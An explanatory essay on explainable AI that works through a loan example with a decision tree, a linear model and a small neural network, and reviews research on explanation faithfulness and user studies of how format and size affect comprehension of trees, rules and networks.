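# What makes an AI model's decisions explainable to people, and how this differs between model types

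## What it means to explain a model's decision to a person

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how people can understand why an AI model decided as it did. A model is a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, how to rank a job applicant or what a photograph shows. A computer usually produces this procedure by adjusting the numbers in it until its decisions fit a large set of past examples. The result can be a one-line rule or a network of millions of numbers.

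Researchers have never agreed on what counts as understanding a model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers called models interpretable without defining the term and meant several different things by it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

### One applicant and three models

A woman with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 applies for a loan. Three models each reject her application.

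One of them is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. This tree refuses anyone whose debt is over 8, unless their income is over 40. Her debt is over 8 and her income is not over 40, so the tree refuses her.

Another is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. Here the score is 0.1 × income − 0.4 × debt, and the model approves if the score is at least 0. Her score is 3 − 4 = −1.

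The last is a small neural network. It also multiplies and adds, but it first passes the inputs through intermediate units that replace any negative result with zero. This network has two of them:

- h1 = max(0, income − 3 × debt)
- h2 = max(0, debt − 5)

The network approves if 0.2 × h1 − 0.3 × h2 + 1 is at least 0. For this applicant, h1 is 30 − 30 = 0 and h2 is 5, so the score is −0.5 and the network does not approve. Networks in real use have the same kinds of parts, but many more of them.

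Suppose a man applies with an income of 45 and a debt of 12, and a bank clerk has to predict each model's decision. Predicting a model's decision for a given input in this way is called forward simulation. The tree approves him because his income is over 40. The linear model gives 4.5 − 4.8 = −0.3 and refuses him. In the network, h1 is 9 and h2 is 7, so the score is 1.8 − 2.1 + 1 = 0.7, and he gets the loan. The clerk can work out all three decisions on paper, but the network takes several lines of arithmetic, while the tree's decision can be read at a glance.

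In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe it in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a person sees an input and the model's output and works out what must change to reach a different output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term for a related task, in which a person sees the original case and then predicts the output for an altered one. The refused woman has a practical interest in the first task, because it would tell her how much debt she must pay off if her income stays at 30, or how much more she must earn if her debt stays at 10.

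| Model | Result at income 30, debt 10 | Approves once debt falls to | Approves once income rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | refused | 8 | just over 40 |
| Linear model | −1, refused | 7.5 | 40 |
| Neural network | −0.5, refused | about 9.4 | 32.5 |

She can read the tree's answer directly from its rule. For the linear model, she has to solve 3 − 0.4 × debt = 0, which gives a debt of 7.5. The network takes more work because its formula changes at exactly her current debt of 10. When her debt is between 5 and 10, both units are active and the score is 0.2 × (30 − 3 × debt) − 0.3 × (debt − 5) + 1, or 8.5 − 0.9 × debt, which is 0 at a debt of about 9.4. When her debt is above 10, h1 stays at zero and the score is 2.5 − 0.3 × debt.

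So one unit of debt counts for 0.6 below a debt of 5, where h2 drops out, for 0.9 between 5 and 10, and for 0.3 above 10. The point where the weight falls to 0.3 also differs between people, because it is where debt equals a third of income. For someone earning 60, it would be 20. No single weight therefore describes the effect of debt in this network, whereas in the linear model the weight is 0.4 for every applicant at every level of debt. The tree has no weight for debt. Paying it down from 10 to 8.1 doesn't change the decision, but paying off another 0.1 does.

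### Kinds of explanation

Decision trees and linear models are called interpretable models because people are supposed to be able to read them directly. A black box is a model whose workings are hidden from the user or too complex to follow. A neural network with millions of weights is a black box, though one with only two units hardly is. A simple formula that a bank keeps secret is also a black box. Some researchers argue that nobody should use black boxes for high-stakes decisions. People who do use them usually rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for an already trained model.

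A common post-hoc explanation is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one and is shown to people in its place. For applicants whose debt is above 5 and below a third of their income, the network reduces to 0.2 × income − 0.9 × debt + 2.5. A bank could show customers that formula as a surrogate, but although it is exact for those applicants, it is unreliable for others. For an income of 20 and a debt of 8, it gives −0.7, a refusal, while the network's real score is 0.1, an approval. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, also uses local surrogates. Lipton describes it as fitting a separate linear model to the black box's behaviour near a single case.

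The bank could also present the decision tree as a surrogate for the network. A surrogate is usually measured by the share of cases in which its decisions match the network's, which here is three out of four, or 75%. The decisions match for the woman (refused), the man with an income of 45 (approved) and the applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 8 (approved). They differ for an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 9, whom the tree refuses and the network approves.

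Feature attributions give each part of the input a score for its contribution to the decision. The linear model supplies them directly: income added 3 and debt subtracted 4. For the network, the scores depend on which changes to the input the method tries. A lower income would not have changed the woman's result, because h1 is already zero, but raising her income by 2.5 would have got her the loan. A method that tried only lower incomes would therefore give income a score of zero. When the input is an image, a text or a time series, designers often overlay the attributions in colour as a heat map. Lipton warned that such maps hold only for the exact input, and that moving a single pixel may give a very different map.

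*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, proposed another kind of explanation for people subject to automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation states that the model returned one result because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned a different result if those inputs had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Their example is also a loan. The bank turned the applicant down because of an income of £30,000, and would have lent at £45,000. Ideally the explanation describes the smallest change that would alter the result, which they called the "closest possible world". They added that the smallest change is not always the most useful one, since some facts about a person are hard to change, and that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than a single one. The woman facing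 the network may be unable to earn another 2.5 but able to pay off 0.6 of debt. Nobody has to understand the network's inner workings to give her this advice, but she can't learn from it how the network treats anyone else.

A counterfactual of this kind is a local explanation, which covers one decision. A global explanation, such as the tree's rule, covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that people need the two for different purposes. Someone who wants a reason for one rejected loan application needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias or scientific insight needs a global one. Language models complicate explanation because they can explain their own answers in ordinary words.

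### Accounts of a good explanation

Lipton began with the model. He distinguished three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output.
- Decomposability: each input, number and calculation has a meaning that someone can put in plain words.
- Algorithmic transparency: there are guarantees about the training procedure, for example a proof that it will arrive at one unique solution.

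All three loan models are simulatable, though simulating the network takes some effort. The linear model is the easiest to decompose because its weights have plain meanings, such as "each unit of debt lowers the score by 0.4", whereas the network's hidden unit h1 has no obvious everyday name. Linear models, unlike deep networks, also have algorithmic transparency, but this property concerns training and is of little help to a refused applicant.

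Lipton's main conclusion was that none of this is inherent to a type of model. A tree with thousands of branches or a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact network. A person may be able to trace a single decision through a tree, because the path to it is short, even when the whole tree is far too big to take in. A readable weight can also be misleading. Lipton noted that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can switch from negative to positive depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still sorts models by Lipton's three kinds, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

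Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. His most important finding was that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why something happened rather than something else they had in mind. Miller calls this alternative the foil, and people often leave it unspoken.

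What counts as a good answer depends on the foil, even when the model and its decision stay the same. Suppose the tree refused the woman a loan and she asks why. If she is thinking of her neighbour, who got a loan with the same debt of 10 but an income of 45, the answer is her income. If she is thinking of last year, when the bank approved her with the same income but a debt of 7, the answer is her debt.

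Miller also found that explanations are selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event; they pick one or two causes out of many, with some bias. Explanations are also social, because the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes. Statements about probability satisfy people less than statements about causes. Miller concluded that giving the full chain of causes behind a decision does not by itself explain it to anyone. This conflicts with Lipton's simulatability, which asks for every step. A page of arithmetic would let the woman check the network's decision, but she would still have to find the part that answers her question. Miller's evidence comes mostly from people explaining everyday events to other people, so applying it to AI models is an argument by analogy, though a reasonable one.

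A later account asks what a person can do after receiving an explanation. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, proposed treating understanding as a set of abilities, in six clusters that tend to become more demanding:

1. Recognising what an output means, for instance that a letter from the bank is a refusal.
2. Assessing whether the output is adequate, or whether something looks wrong or unfair.
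3. Predicting what the model will do.
4. Intervening, either on the input to get a different result or on the model to change how it works.
5. Explaining the decision or the model in terms of causes and parts. Speith and colleagues put this on the same level as intervening.
6. Designing a system that meets given requirements.

Forward simulation tests whether a person can predict a model's decision. Asking them to find a change that would reverse the decision tests whether they can intervene. Speith and colleagues point out that intervening means reasoning backwards from a chosen outcome to the conditions that would produce it. Different people need different abilities. A rejected job applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, while an auditor has to predict whether the system will keep treating groups fairly.

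Speith and colleagues address the objection that someone can show an ability without understanding anything, by parroting an explanation or guessing well. They argue that this is not really explaining or predicting, and that a careful test can expose it, for example by asking for predictions on a range of altered cases. They concede that abilities may not capture everything philosophers mean by understanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts their approach for writing software requirements, and counts a person as understanding something if they have one or more of the abilities. Taken literally, this is a low standard, since a person could meet it merely by recognising a refusal.

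*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people can predict a model's decisions without knowing its rule. In the experiment, 200 participants saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether each curve had a peak or a valley at one particular place. A heat map marked that place, with accuracy that varied by group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback, a task known as forward simulation. In the group with fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 right. Only 12 of those 23 could then name the peaks or valleys as what the AI was using, while nine described some other pattern and two reported none. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap may come from the difficulty of describing a shape in words. Even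 so, a high score in forward simulation is not evidence that a person knows the model's rule.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

None of these accounts explicitly requires the explanation to be true. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be wholly true, and that this need not matter. Scientists understand the world through idealised models that are literally false, and a surrogate model can likewise help a person understand a neural network, provided it suits their background and purposes.

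The loan example shows the risk in that position. Suppose the bank decides with the linear model, but a separate program writes its letters and uses the network's threshold to tell the woman that she would have got the loan with a debt of 9.4. She finds the explanation reasonable, pays off 0.6 and applies again. The linear model now gives 3 − 3.76 = −0.76, so the bank refuses her again.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, described the letter's fault in general terms. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it in weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with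 their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility more sharply as the power to convince someone of the model's prediction, regardless of whether the model is right or the explanation is faithful.

People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to the model or only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that anyone who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Asking people which explanations they like therefore measures plausibility. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, similarly distinguished descriptive from persuasive explanations, and warned that researchers who tune explanations to people's preferences may build people's biases into the explanations.

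People's sense of their own understanding is also unreliable. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants with fully correct heat maps predicted 69% of the AI's decisions on average, and 59% of them agreed that they understood how it worked. Participants whose heat maps overlapped the right place by only 55% predicted 52.5% of decisions on average, barely better than tossing a coin, but 37% of them agreed that they understood.

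Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. Researchers had treated attention weights, which show how strongly a language-processing network draws on each word, as inherently interpretable until studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflected what drove the output. Jacovi and Goldberg added that no explanation simpler than the model can be perfectly faithful, because simplifying loses information. They therefore wanted researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. That brings them closer to Páez than it first appears. The linear formula for the loan network is a good explanation for applicants in its region, as long as someone tells other applicants that it does not apply to them.

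### How researchers test explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, which most later work has kept.

At the most demanding level, experts use the explanations in their real work, such as diagnosing patients, and the researcher checks whether they do it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it important to compare the results with what people achieve when another human does the explaining. Such studies test most directly whether explanations help people do their work, but they are slow and expensive.

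At the middle level, lay people do a simplified task, which may be choosing the better of two explanations or carrying out forward or counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the correct answer is whatever the model decides, even when the model is wrong. Other studies test whether explanations help people make good decisions, and Jacovi and Goldberg used a thought experiment to show why the difference matters. In it, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

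The least expensive level of evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers compute a score, such as the number of branches in a decision tree or how often a surrogate model agrees with the model it imitates. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this appropriate mainly after experiments with people have shown that the score tracks something people benefit from.

In practice, the field has relied heavily on computed scores. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched the literature and found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Of these, 253 used terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and 128 (0.7%) included some form of human study. A keyword search misses some studies and counts some papers that weren't trying to explain anything to people, so the exact percentage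 is unreliable, but human studies would still be rare even if the true share were several times higher.

Where researchers do test people, a score has to beat chance level, which is what a person would get by guessing. Chance level is 50% when there are two equally common decisions. But if a bank's model refuses eight applicants in ten, anyone who always answers "refused" will be right 80% of the time. Scores from a small number of trials are also noisy. On 20 evenly balanced questions, about 6% of people who guess at random will get 14 or more right. Averages can also mislead. The 69% in the experiment by Baer and colleagues was an average of one cluster of people who predicted very well and another who stayed near 50%.

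People who predict a model's decisions better than chance may be using their own knowledge rather than the explanation. Someone who has never seen any of the three loan models will guess that heavy debt leads to refusal, and will often be right. If people predict 75% of decisions correctly from the application alone and 80% with an explanation, the explanation has added 5 percentage points. Researchers call this difference the simulatability gain, and measuring it requires a group that sees no explanation. Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves so that prior knowledge would not help, but every group in their study saw a heat map. They therefore could not tell whether people with poor heat maps did badly because the maps had no usable information or because the maps drew attention away from the right place.

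Some experiments include a placebo for comparison, an explanation that looks real but has no relevant content. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who received empty explanations while working on puzzles were about as satisfied as people who received useful ones, though the useful explanations led to higher puzzle scores. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether narratives written by a language model helped people judge how large another model's error was. Every condition also included the input data and feature attributions. Accuracy was 45.0% with no narrative, 47.9% with the correct narrative and 45.8% with a narrative written for a different case, differences too small to distinguish from noise. The correct narratives still raised average confidence from 3.81 to 3.95.

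## Decision tables, trees and rule sets: how format and size affect readers

Two models can return the same decision for every possible applicant, yet one can be harder to read than the other. The difference must then come from the layout or length rather than the type of logic.

### One classifier in three formats

Suppose the bank in the loan example also starts to consider guarantors. It now approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a debt of 8 or less, an income over 40, and a guarantor. Here is that classifier as a decision table:

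| Debt 8 or less? | Income over 40? | Guarantor? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | either | refuse |

As a decision tree, it looks like this:

- Is the debt 8 or less?
  - Yes. Is the income over 40?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No. Is there a guarantor? If yes, approve; if no, refuse.
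  - No. Is the income over 40?
    - Yes. Is there a guarantor? If yes, approve; if no, refuse.
    - No: refuse.

And as a list of rules:

1. If the debt is 8 or less and the income is over 40, approve.
2. If the debt is 8 or less and there is a guarantor, approve.
3. If the income is over 40 and there is a guarantor, approve.
4. Refuse everyone else.

The rules are the shortest version, but to confirm a refusal the reader has to check that none of the first three rules applies. An applicant with a debt of 7, an income of 45 and a guarantor satisfies all three but fits only one row of the table. A table in which every case fits exactly one row is called a single-hit table.

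The guarantor question appears twice in the tree, with identical branches below it. Mues, Baesens and colleagues described this copying as one of the main drawbacks of trees, because it can make them too large for experts to check. Tables can also grow quickly. The three yes-or-no conditions here have eight combinations, which merge into six rows, but ten conditions would have 1,024 combinations before any merging.

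### Tables against trees and rules

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested these formats on credit scoring, the assessment of loan applicants. Business students who had never used any of the formats had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded whether each answer was right, how long it took and how confident the student was.

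The students answered more accurately with single-hit tables than with the other formats, and they preferred them. With larger models, they were less accurate, less confident and slower to answer, although these effects were weaker in parts of the experiment. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that beyond some level of complexity a model stops being useful in practice.

The loan classifier suggests one reason why tables might help. To check the statement "the bank never approves anyone with a debt over 8 and no guarantor" in the table, a reader can run down two columns and find that both matching rows end in refusal. With the rules, the reader has to notice that each approving rule requires either a low debt or a guarantor.

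It is less clear how far the result extends beyond beginners. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, pointed out that the study behind this result used only inexperienced business students and models with two possible outcomes. Preferences also vary between settings. In *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* (Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues, 1992), users preferred trees to tables for decisions in games. That doesn't contradict the accuracy result, since people may prefer a format they make more mistakes with.

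### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the complexity of explanations while keeping their format fixed. They used decision sets, collections of if-then rules, which they wrote by hand to resemble the output of a learning algorithm. To stop participants from relying on what they already knew, they made the rules about aliens, recommending food in one domain and medicine in the other. Every question concerned a new alien.

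Participants did three tasks. In forward simulation, they used the rules to choose a suitable food or medicine. In verification, they saw a recommendation and judged whether it agreed with the rules. In counterfactual simulation, one fact about the alien changed, and they had to say whether this affected the correctness of the recommendation.

The researchers varied the length of the decision set, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same condition appeared. In the loan example, a newly defined concept might be "a secure applicant has a debt of 8 or less and an income over 40", followed by rules about secure applicants. Without this concept, each rule that needs the two conditions would have to state them both.

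Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but kept 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who could already use such rules. The response times below are for correct answers only.

| What varied | Range | Extra time per added unit |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the decision set | 2 to 10 | about 1 second |
| Terms in each rule's output | 2 or 5 | about 2 seconds |
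| Defined concepts | 1 to 5 | about 6 seconds |
| Appearances of a condition | 2 to 5 | 1 to 2 seconds, too small to tell from noise |

At these rates, going from one defined concept to five adds about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten adds eight or nine. The number of concepts had a statistically significant effect in both domains, but length did in only one. Repeated conditions mattered least, although designers of rule-learning algorithms had often tried to avoid overlapping rules, which reduces repetition.

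People took about 8 seconds longer to answer in one domain, and 13 in the other, when the rules used named concepts instead of spelling out the conditions each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggested that a reader can find the answer in one long line when the conditions are spelled out, but otherwise has to read both the definition of a named concept and the rule that uses it.

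None of these variations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They could still reduce accuracy in other settings, because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and people could spend longer on the harder sets. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time pressure.

The task did affect accuracy. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions in one domain, and less than a fifth as high in the other. Someone who can work out a model's decision may still struggle to say what would change it.

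Participants also rated how hard each decision set was to use, and these ratings mostly followed the response times. Lage and colleagues cautioned that participants may have disliked whatever slowed them down, because online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

### Where the answer sits in a tree

A reader with one case to classify follows a single path through a tree and can ignore the rest. Lipton had made this point in theory, and Piltaver and colleagues measured its effect. They define "question depth" as the depth of the deepest leaf, or end point, that a reader must reach to answer a question. For the woman with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, the reader reaches a refusal in the loan tree at depth 2. For the man with an income of 45 and a debt of 12, the reader must also check for a guarantor, so the depth is 3.

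The trees in the experiment sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, and had between 3 and 11 leaves. Fifty-two computer scientists, other IT specialists and informatics students answered all 98 questions, and another 17 people did only the classification task. There were four tasks with measured answers:

- Classifying an animal: 97.6% correct.
- Checking whether the tree agreed with a statement: 96.0% correct.
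- Saying which of an animal's properties would have to change, or stay the same, to put it in a different class: 87.7% correct.
- Finding an unusual property within a class, such as a bird that cannot fly: 72.8% correct.

Question depth had the most consistent effect. Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons in the classification task that varied only the depth, and deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of them. More leaves and more branches at each split also slowed people down, but only on nontrivial questions. Accuracy in classification hardly changed because almost everyone answered correctly. In the other tasks, people tended to make more errors on deeper questions, but the differences were not statistically significant.

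Readers took longer and made more mistakes when checking a negated statement than a positive one, and this wording had a larger effect than the tree's depth, leaves or branches.

Experience also helped, mostly in the harder tasks. Data-mining experts found the unusual property 89% of the time and students 64%, but the two groups did equally well when checking statements. An experiment with only students, like the one on credit scoring, may therefore make some tasks look harder than they are for professionals.

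Participants rated the difficulty of 11 whole trees without a question to answer. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. The number of leaves is therefore a good guide to how difficult a small tree looks, but a poorer guide to how long someone will need for a particular case.

A larger tree can be quicker to use than a smaller one. In a tree with four leaves, all at depth 2, every case takes two questions. A lopsided tree with six leaves can take fewer on average. If 80% of cases end after the first question and the rest are spread evenly over leaves at depths 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.04 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5) = 1.56 questions. Piltaver and colleagues therefore recommended putting the most common and most important cases near the top.

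They also recommended drawing trees instead of printing them as plain text, and giving the properties meaningful names. Participants strongly favoured both, but nobody measured whether these changes helped them answer faster or more accurately. Participants disagreed about how many branches each split should have. Of those with a clear preference between two trees with the same number of leaves, half chose the deeper tree with two branches at each split and half chose the shallower one with three.

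### When longer rules seem more plausible

People do not always favour the smaller model. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes two properties that researchers often treat as one. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. Most of the evidence for short models concerns comprehensibility.

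Earlier studies had given reasons for doubt. Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. In a 2011 experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson, students judged larger models more understandable on a labour dataset, where the researchers expected them to know the subject. The students favoured smaller models on a dataset about contact lenses, which the researchers did not expect them to know much about.

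Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online participants 158 pairs of machine-generated rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. Each pair had a short rule and a long one, which covered similar numbers of cases. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

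People showed no general preference for short rules across the 1,002 judgments. The researchers correlated rule length with plausibility on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values mean that people found longer rules more plausible. The correlation was 0.37 for rules about mushrooms and 0.20 for rules about the quality of life in cities. It was indistinguishable from zero for traffic accidents (0.05) and film ratings (−0.01).

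People may have preferred longer rules because they misread "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, and someone who reads a rule that way will think each extra condition makes it cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the test with people who had first passed questions on the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The stricter entry test excluded far more people (44% instead of 13% for mushrooms), so the second group may have differed from the first in other ways.

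A long rule may also describe a class more fully. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but a reader learns more about elephants from a description that also mentions the tusks, big ears and thick grey skin.

Judgments of plausibility can also be poor guides to a rule's quality. In another experiment, participants saw how many films each rule covered and what share of them it got right. Their preferences correlated with the share (0.24) but not with the number of films. One rule was that English-language films are bad, which was true of 52% of 995 films. The competing rule added the condition that the film came out in 2010, and was right for 53% of 55 films. On 55 films, that one-point advantage is less than one film, so the first rule has much better evidence.

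None of these participants had to apply the rules to new cases, so the results don't contradict the measurements showing that longer models are harder to use. They show only that shortening a model to make it easier to use may also make it less convincing.

### Reading more into an explanation than it states

A reader can fully understand an explanation and still form a false belief about the model. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. The model was either a decision tree or a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

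For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be settled from the explanation. For example, a bar chart of feature importance showed how much the model relied on each medical measurement overall. A reader could tell from it that glucose was the most important, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise or lower the predicted risk, because the chart didn't show the direction of each measurement's effect.

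| Explanation | Correct on what it stated |
|---|---|
| Chart of decisions as two measurements vary | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% |
| The model itself, as a tree or an equation | 50% |

People did worse on statements that the explanations gave too little information to judge. With counterfactual explanations, 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer, significantly more than with the other three. Participants most often over-interpreted the chart of decisions and the feature importance, the two explanations they rated easiest to understand. With feature importance and with the model itself, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

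Some of this may come from the answer options. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. People who are reluctant to give that answer in any quiz would appear to have misread the explanations. The statements also differed between explanations, and Xuan and colleagues tried to make them equally difficult but could not be sure they were. Participants who did better on the stated information did no worse on the rest, so the results don't show that understanding an explanation causes people to over-interpret it.

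Participants also tended to assume that the property at the top of a decision tree was the most important one. The loan tree starts with debt, but the bank's rule of "at least two of three" treats debt, income and a guarantor alike, so the tree could have started with any of them.

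## A decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network worked by hand

Tables, trees and rule sets all sort cases by yes-or-no conditions. Logistic regressions and neural networks use arithmetic instead, so people comparing them with trees have to do different kinds of work. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) paid 1,000 people online to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, to test the common belief that the first two are easier to understand. The same four researchers describe the design more fully in a longer version, Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019).

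### What the participants did

Each participant worked with one model of each type, in random order, and answered two questions about each. The first was a forward simulation question with a yes or no answer. For the second, the researchers changed one number in the input slightly and asked for the new decision. They call this a "what if" question, and it is a form of counterfactual simulation. The survey took about half an hour on average.

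The inputs were numbers with names such as a and b, and had no real-world meaning. For three datasets, the researchers drew random points with two, four or eight coordinates and labelled each point by whether one particular coordinate was negative. They then rotated the points so that the label depended on all the coordinates. A fourth dataset had two coordinates and no rotation, so one coordinate determined every label. All the trained models classified at least 99% of new points correctly.

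For the decision tree, participants followed the branches of a diagram to an answer. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet. They multiplied each input by its weight, added up the products and a constant, and put the total into the formula 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)), which they could type into Google's search bar. The answer was yes if the result was at least 0.5. Anyone who noticed that this happens exactly when the total is at least 0 could skip the formula.

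The network used the same kind of worksheet, repeated for every unit, with one page per layer. The paper describes one hidden layer of three units, but the screens in the longer version show two such layers. The table follows those screens for a = −85 and b = −17, leaving out terms with a weight of zero.

| Page | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f = max(0, −2.42a + 0.84) | 206.54 |
| 1 | g = max(0, −0.21a + 0.05b − 0.58) | 16.42 |
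| 1 | h = max(0, 1.32a + 0.06b + 0.31) | 0 |
| 2 | j = max(0, −0.83) | 0 |
| 2 | k = max(0, −1.02f − 0.89g + 0.81h + 4.09) | 0 |
| 2 | l = max(0, −0.39f − 0.23g + 0.31h − 0.73) | 0 |
| 3 | total = 2k + 0.57l − 4.78 | −4.78 |

The total is negative, so the decision is no. With the zero terms included, a participant had to do 18 multiplications, 18 additions and six comparisons with zero to reach that decision. A logistic regression with two inputs takes two multiplications and two additions.

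The "what if" question then changed a to −89. Participants could see their earlier calculations but did not get a new worksheet. An alert reader could answer without redoing the sums, because k came to −221 and l to −85 before the comparison with zero, and changing a by 4 cannot raise either above zero. The decision therefore stays the same.

The researchers balanced the inputs so that the correct answer was yes half of the time, both before and after the change, and the decision changed in half of the pairs. Always answering yes would therefore score 50% on each question. Someone who got the original decision right and assumed that the small change made no difference would also be right about the changed input half of the time. A person who tossed a coin for each question would get both right 25% of the time.

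### The results

The analysis covers the 930 people who solved a simple addition and said they had answered to the best of their ability.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

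People did significantly better with trees than with either of the other models on every measure. They also did better with logistic regression than with the network on the changed input and at getting both answers right. On the original input, the difference between logistic regression and the network was too small to distinguish from noise. Slack and colleagues thought this might be because the two worksheets were so similar.

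Slack and colleagues call a model "locally interpretable" if people can do both tasks. They concluded that trees and logistic regressions meet this definition and that the network does not, because 54% on the changed input was not significantly better than guessing. The result for the network depends partly on how they corrected for false alarms. They had considered 28 tests, so they multiplied every p-value (here, the probability of a score at least this far from 50% if everyone guessed) by 28. The network's corrected p-value was 0.78, which means it was about 0.03 before the correction, so people probably did slightly better than chance.

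Mistakes on the original input also carried over to the changed one. Of the 556 people who got the network's original decision right, 61% got the changed one right. Of the 374 who got the original wrong, only 43% got the changed one right. Someone who miscalculates the original decision, and then correctly sees that the change makes no difference, will get both wrong. Part of the network's low score therefore comes from arithmetic mistakes. The order of the models doesn't depend on these mistakes, though. Among people who got the original decision right, 83% answered the "what if" question correctly for the tree, 72% for the logistic regression and 61% for the network.

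The scores may all be a little high. Most of the 70 people left out had said they did not answer to the best of their ability, but emails to the researchers suggested that many had worked hard and simply doubted their answers.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure that would work for any type of model. They proposed the runtime operation count, the number of basic operations a computer performs to classify one input.

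A tree uses three operations for each question: looking up the input's value, checking whether the path has reached an end point, and choosing a branch. In the paper's example tree, the input a = −80, b = 200 takes five questions and 17 operations, while a = −64, b = 115 takes ten questions and 32 operations. Both totals equal three times the number of questions, plus two. By this rule, the loan tree uses eight operations for the woman it refused and five for an applicant with a debt of 7. A logistic regression or a network uses the same number of operations for every input.

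Participants took longer when there were more operations, whatever the model. With trees, their accuracy also clearly fell as the number of operations rose. Accuracy showed no clear trend with logistic regressions and networks, perhaps because their operation counts varied less or because the count matters less for those models.

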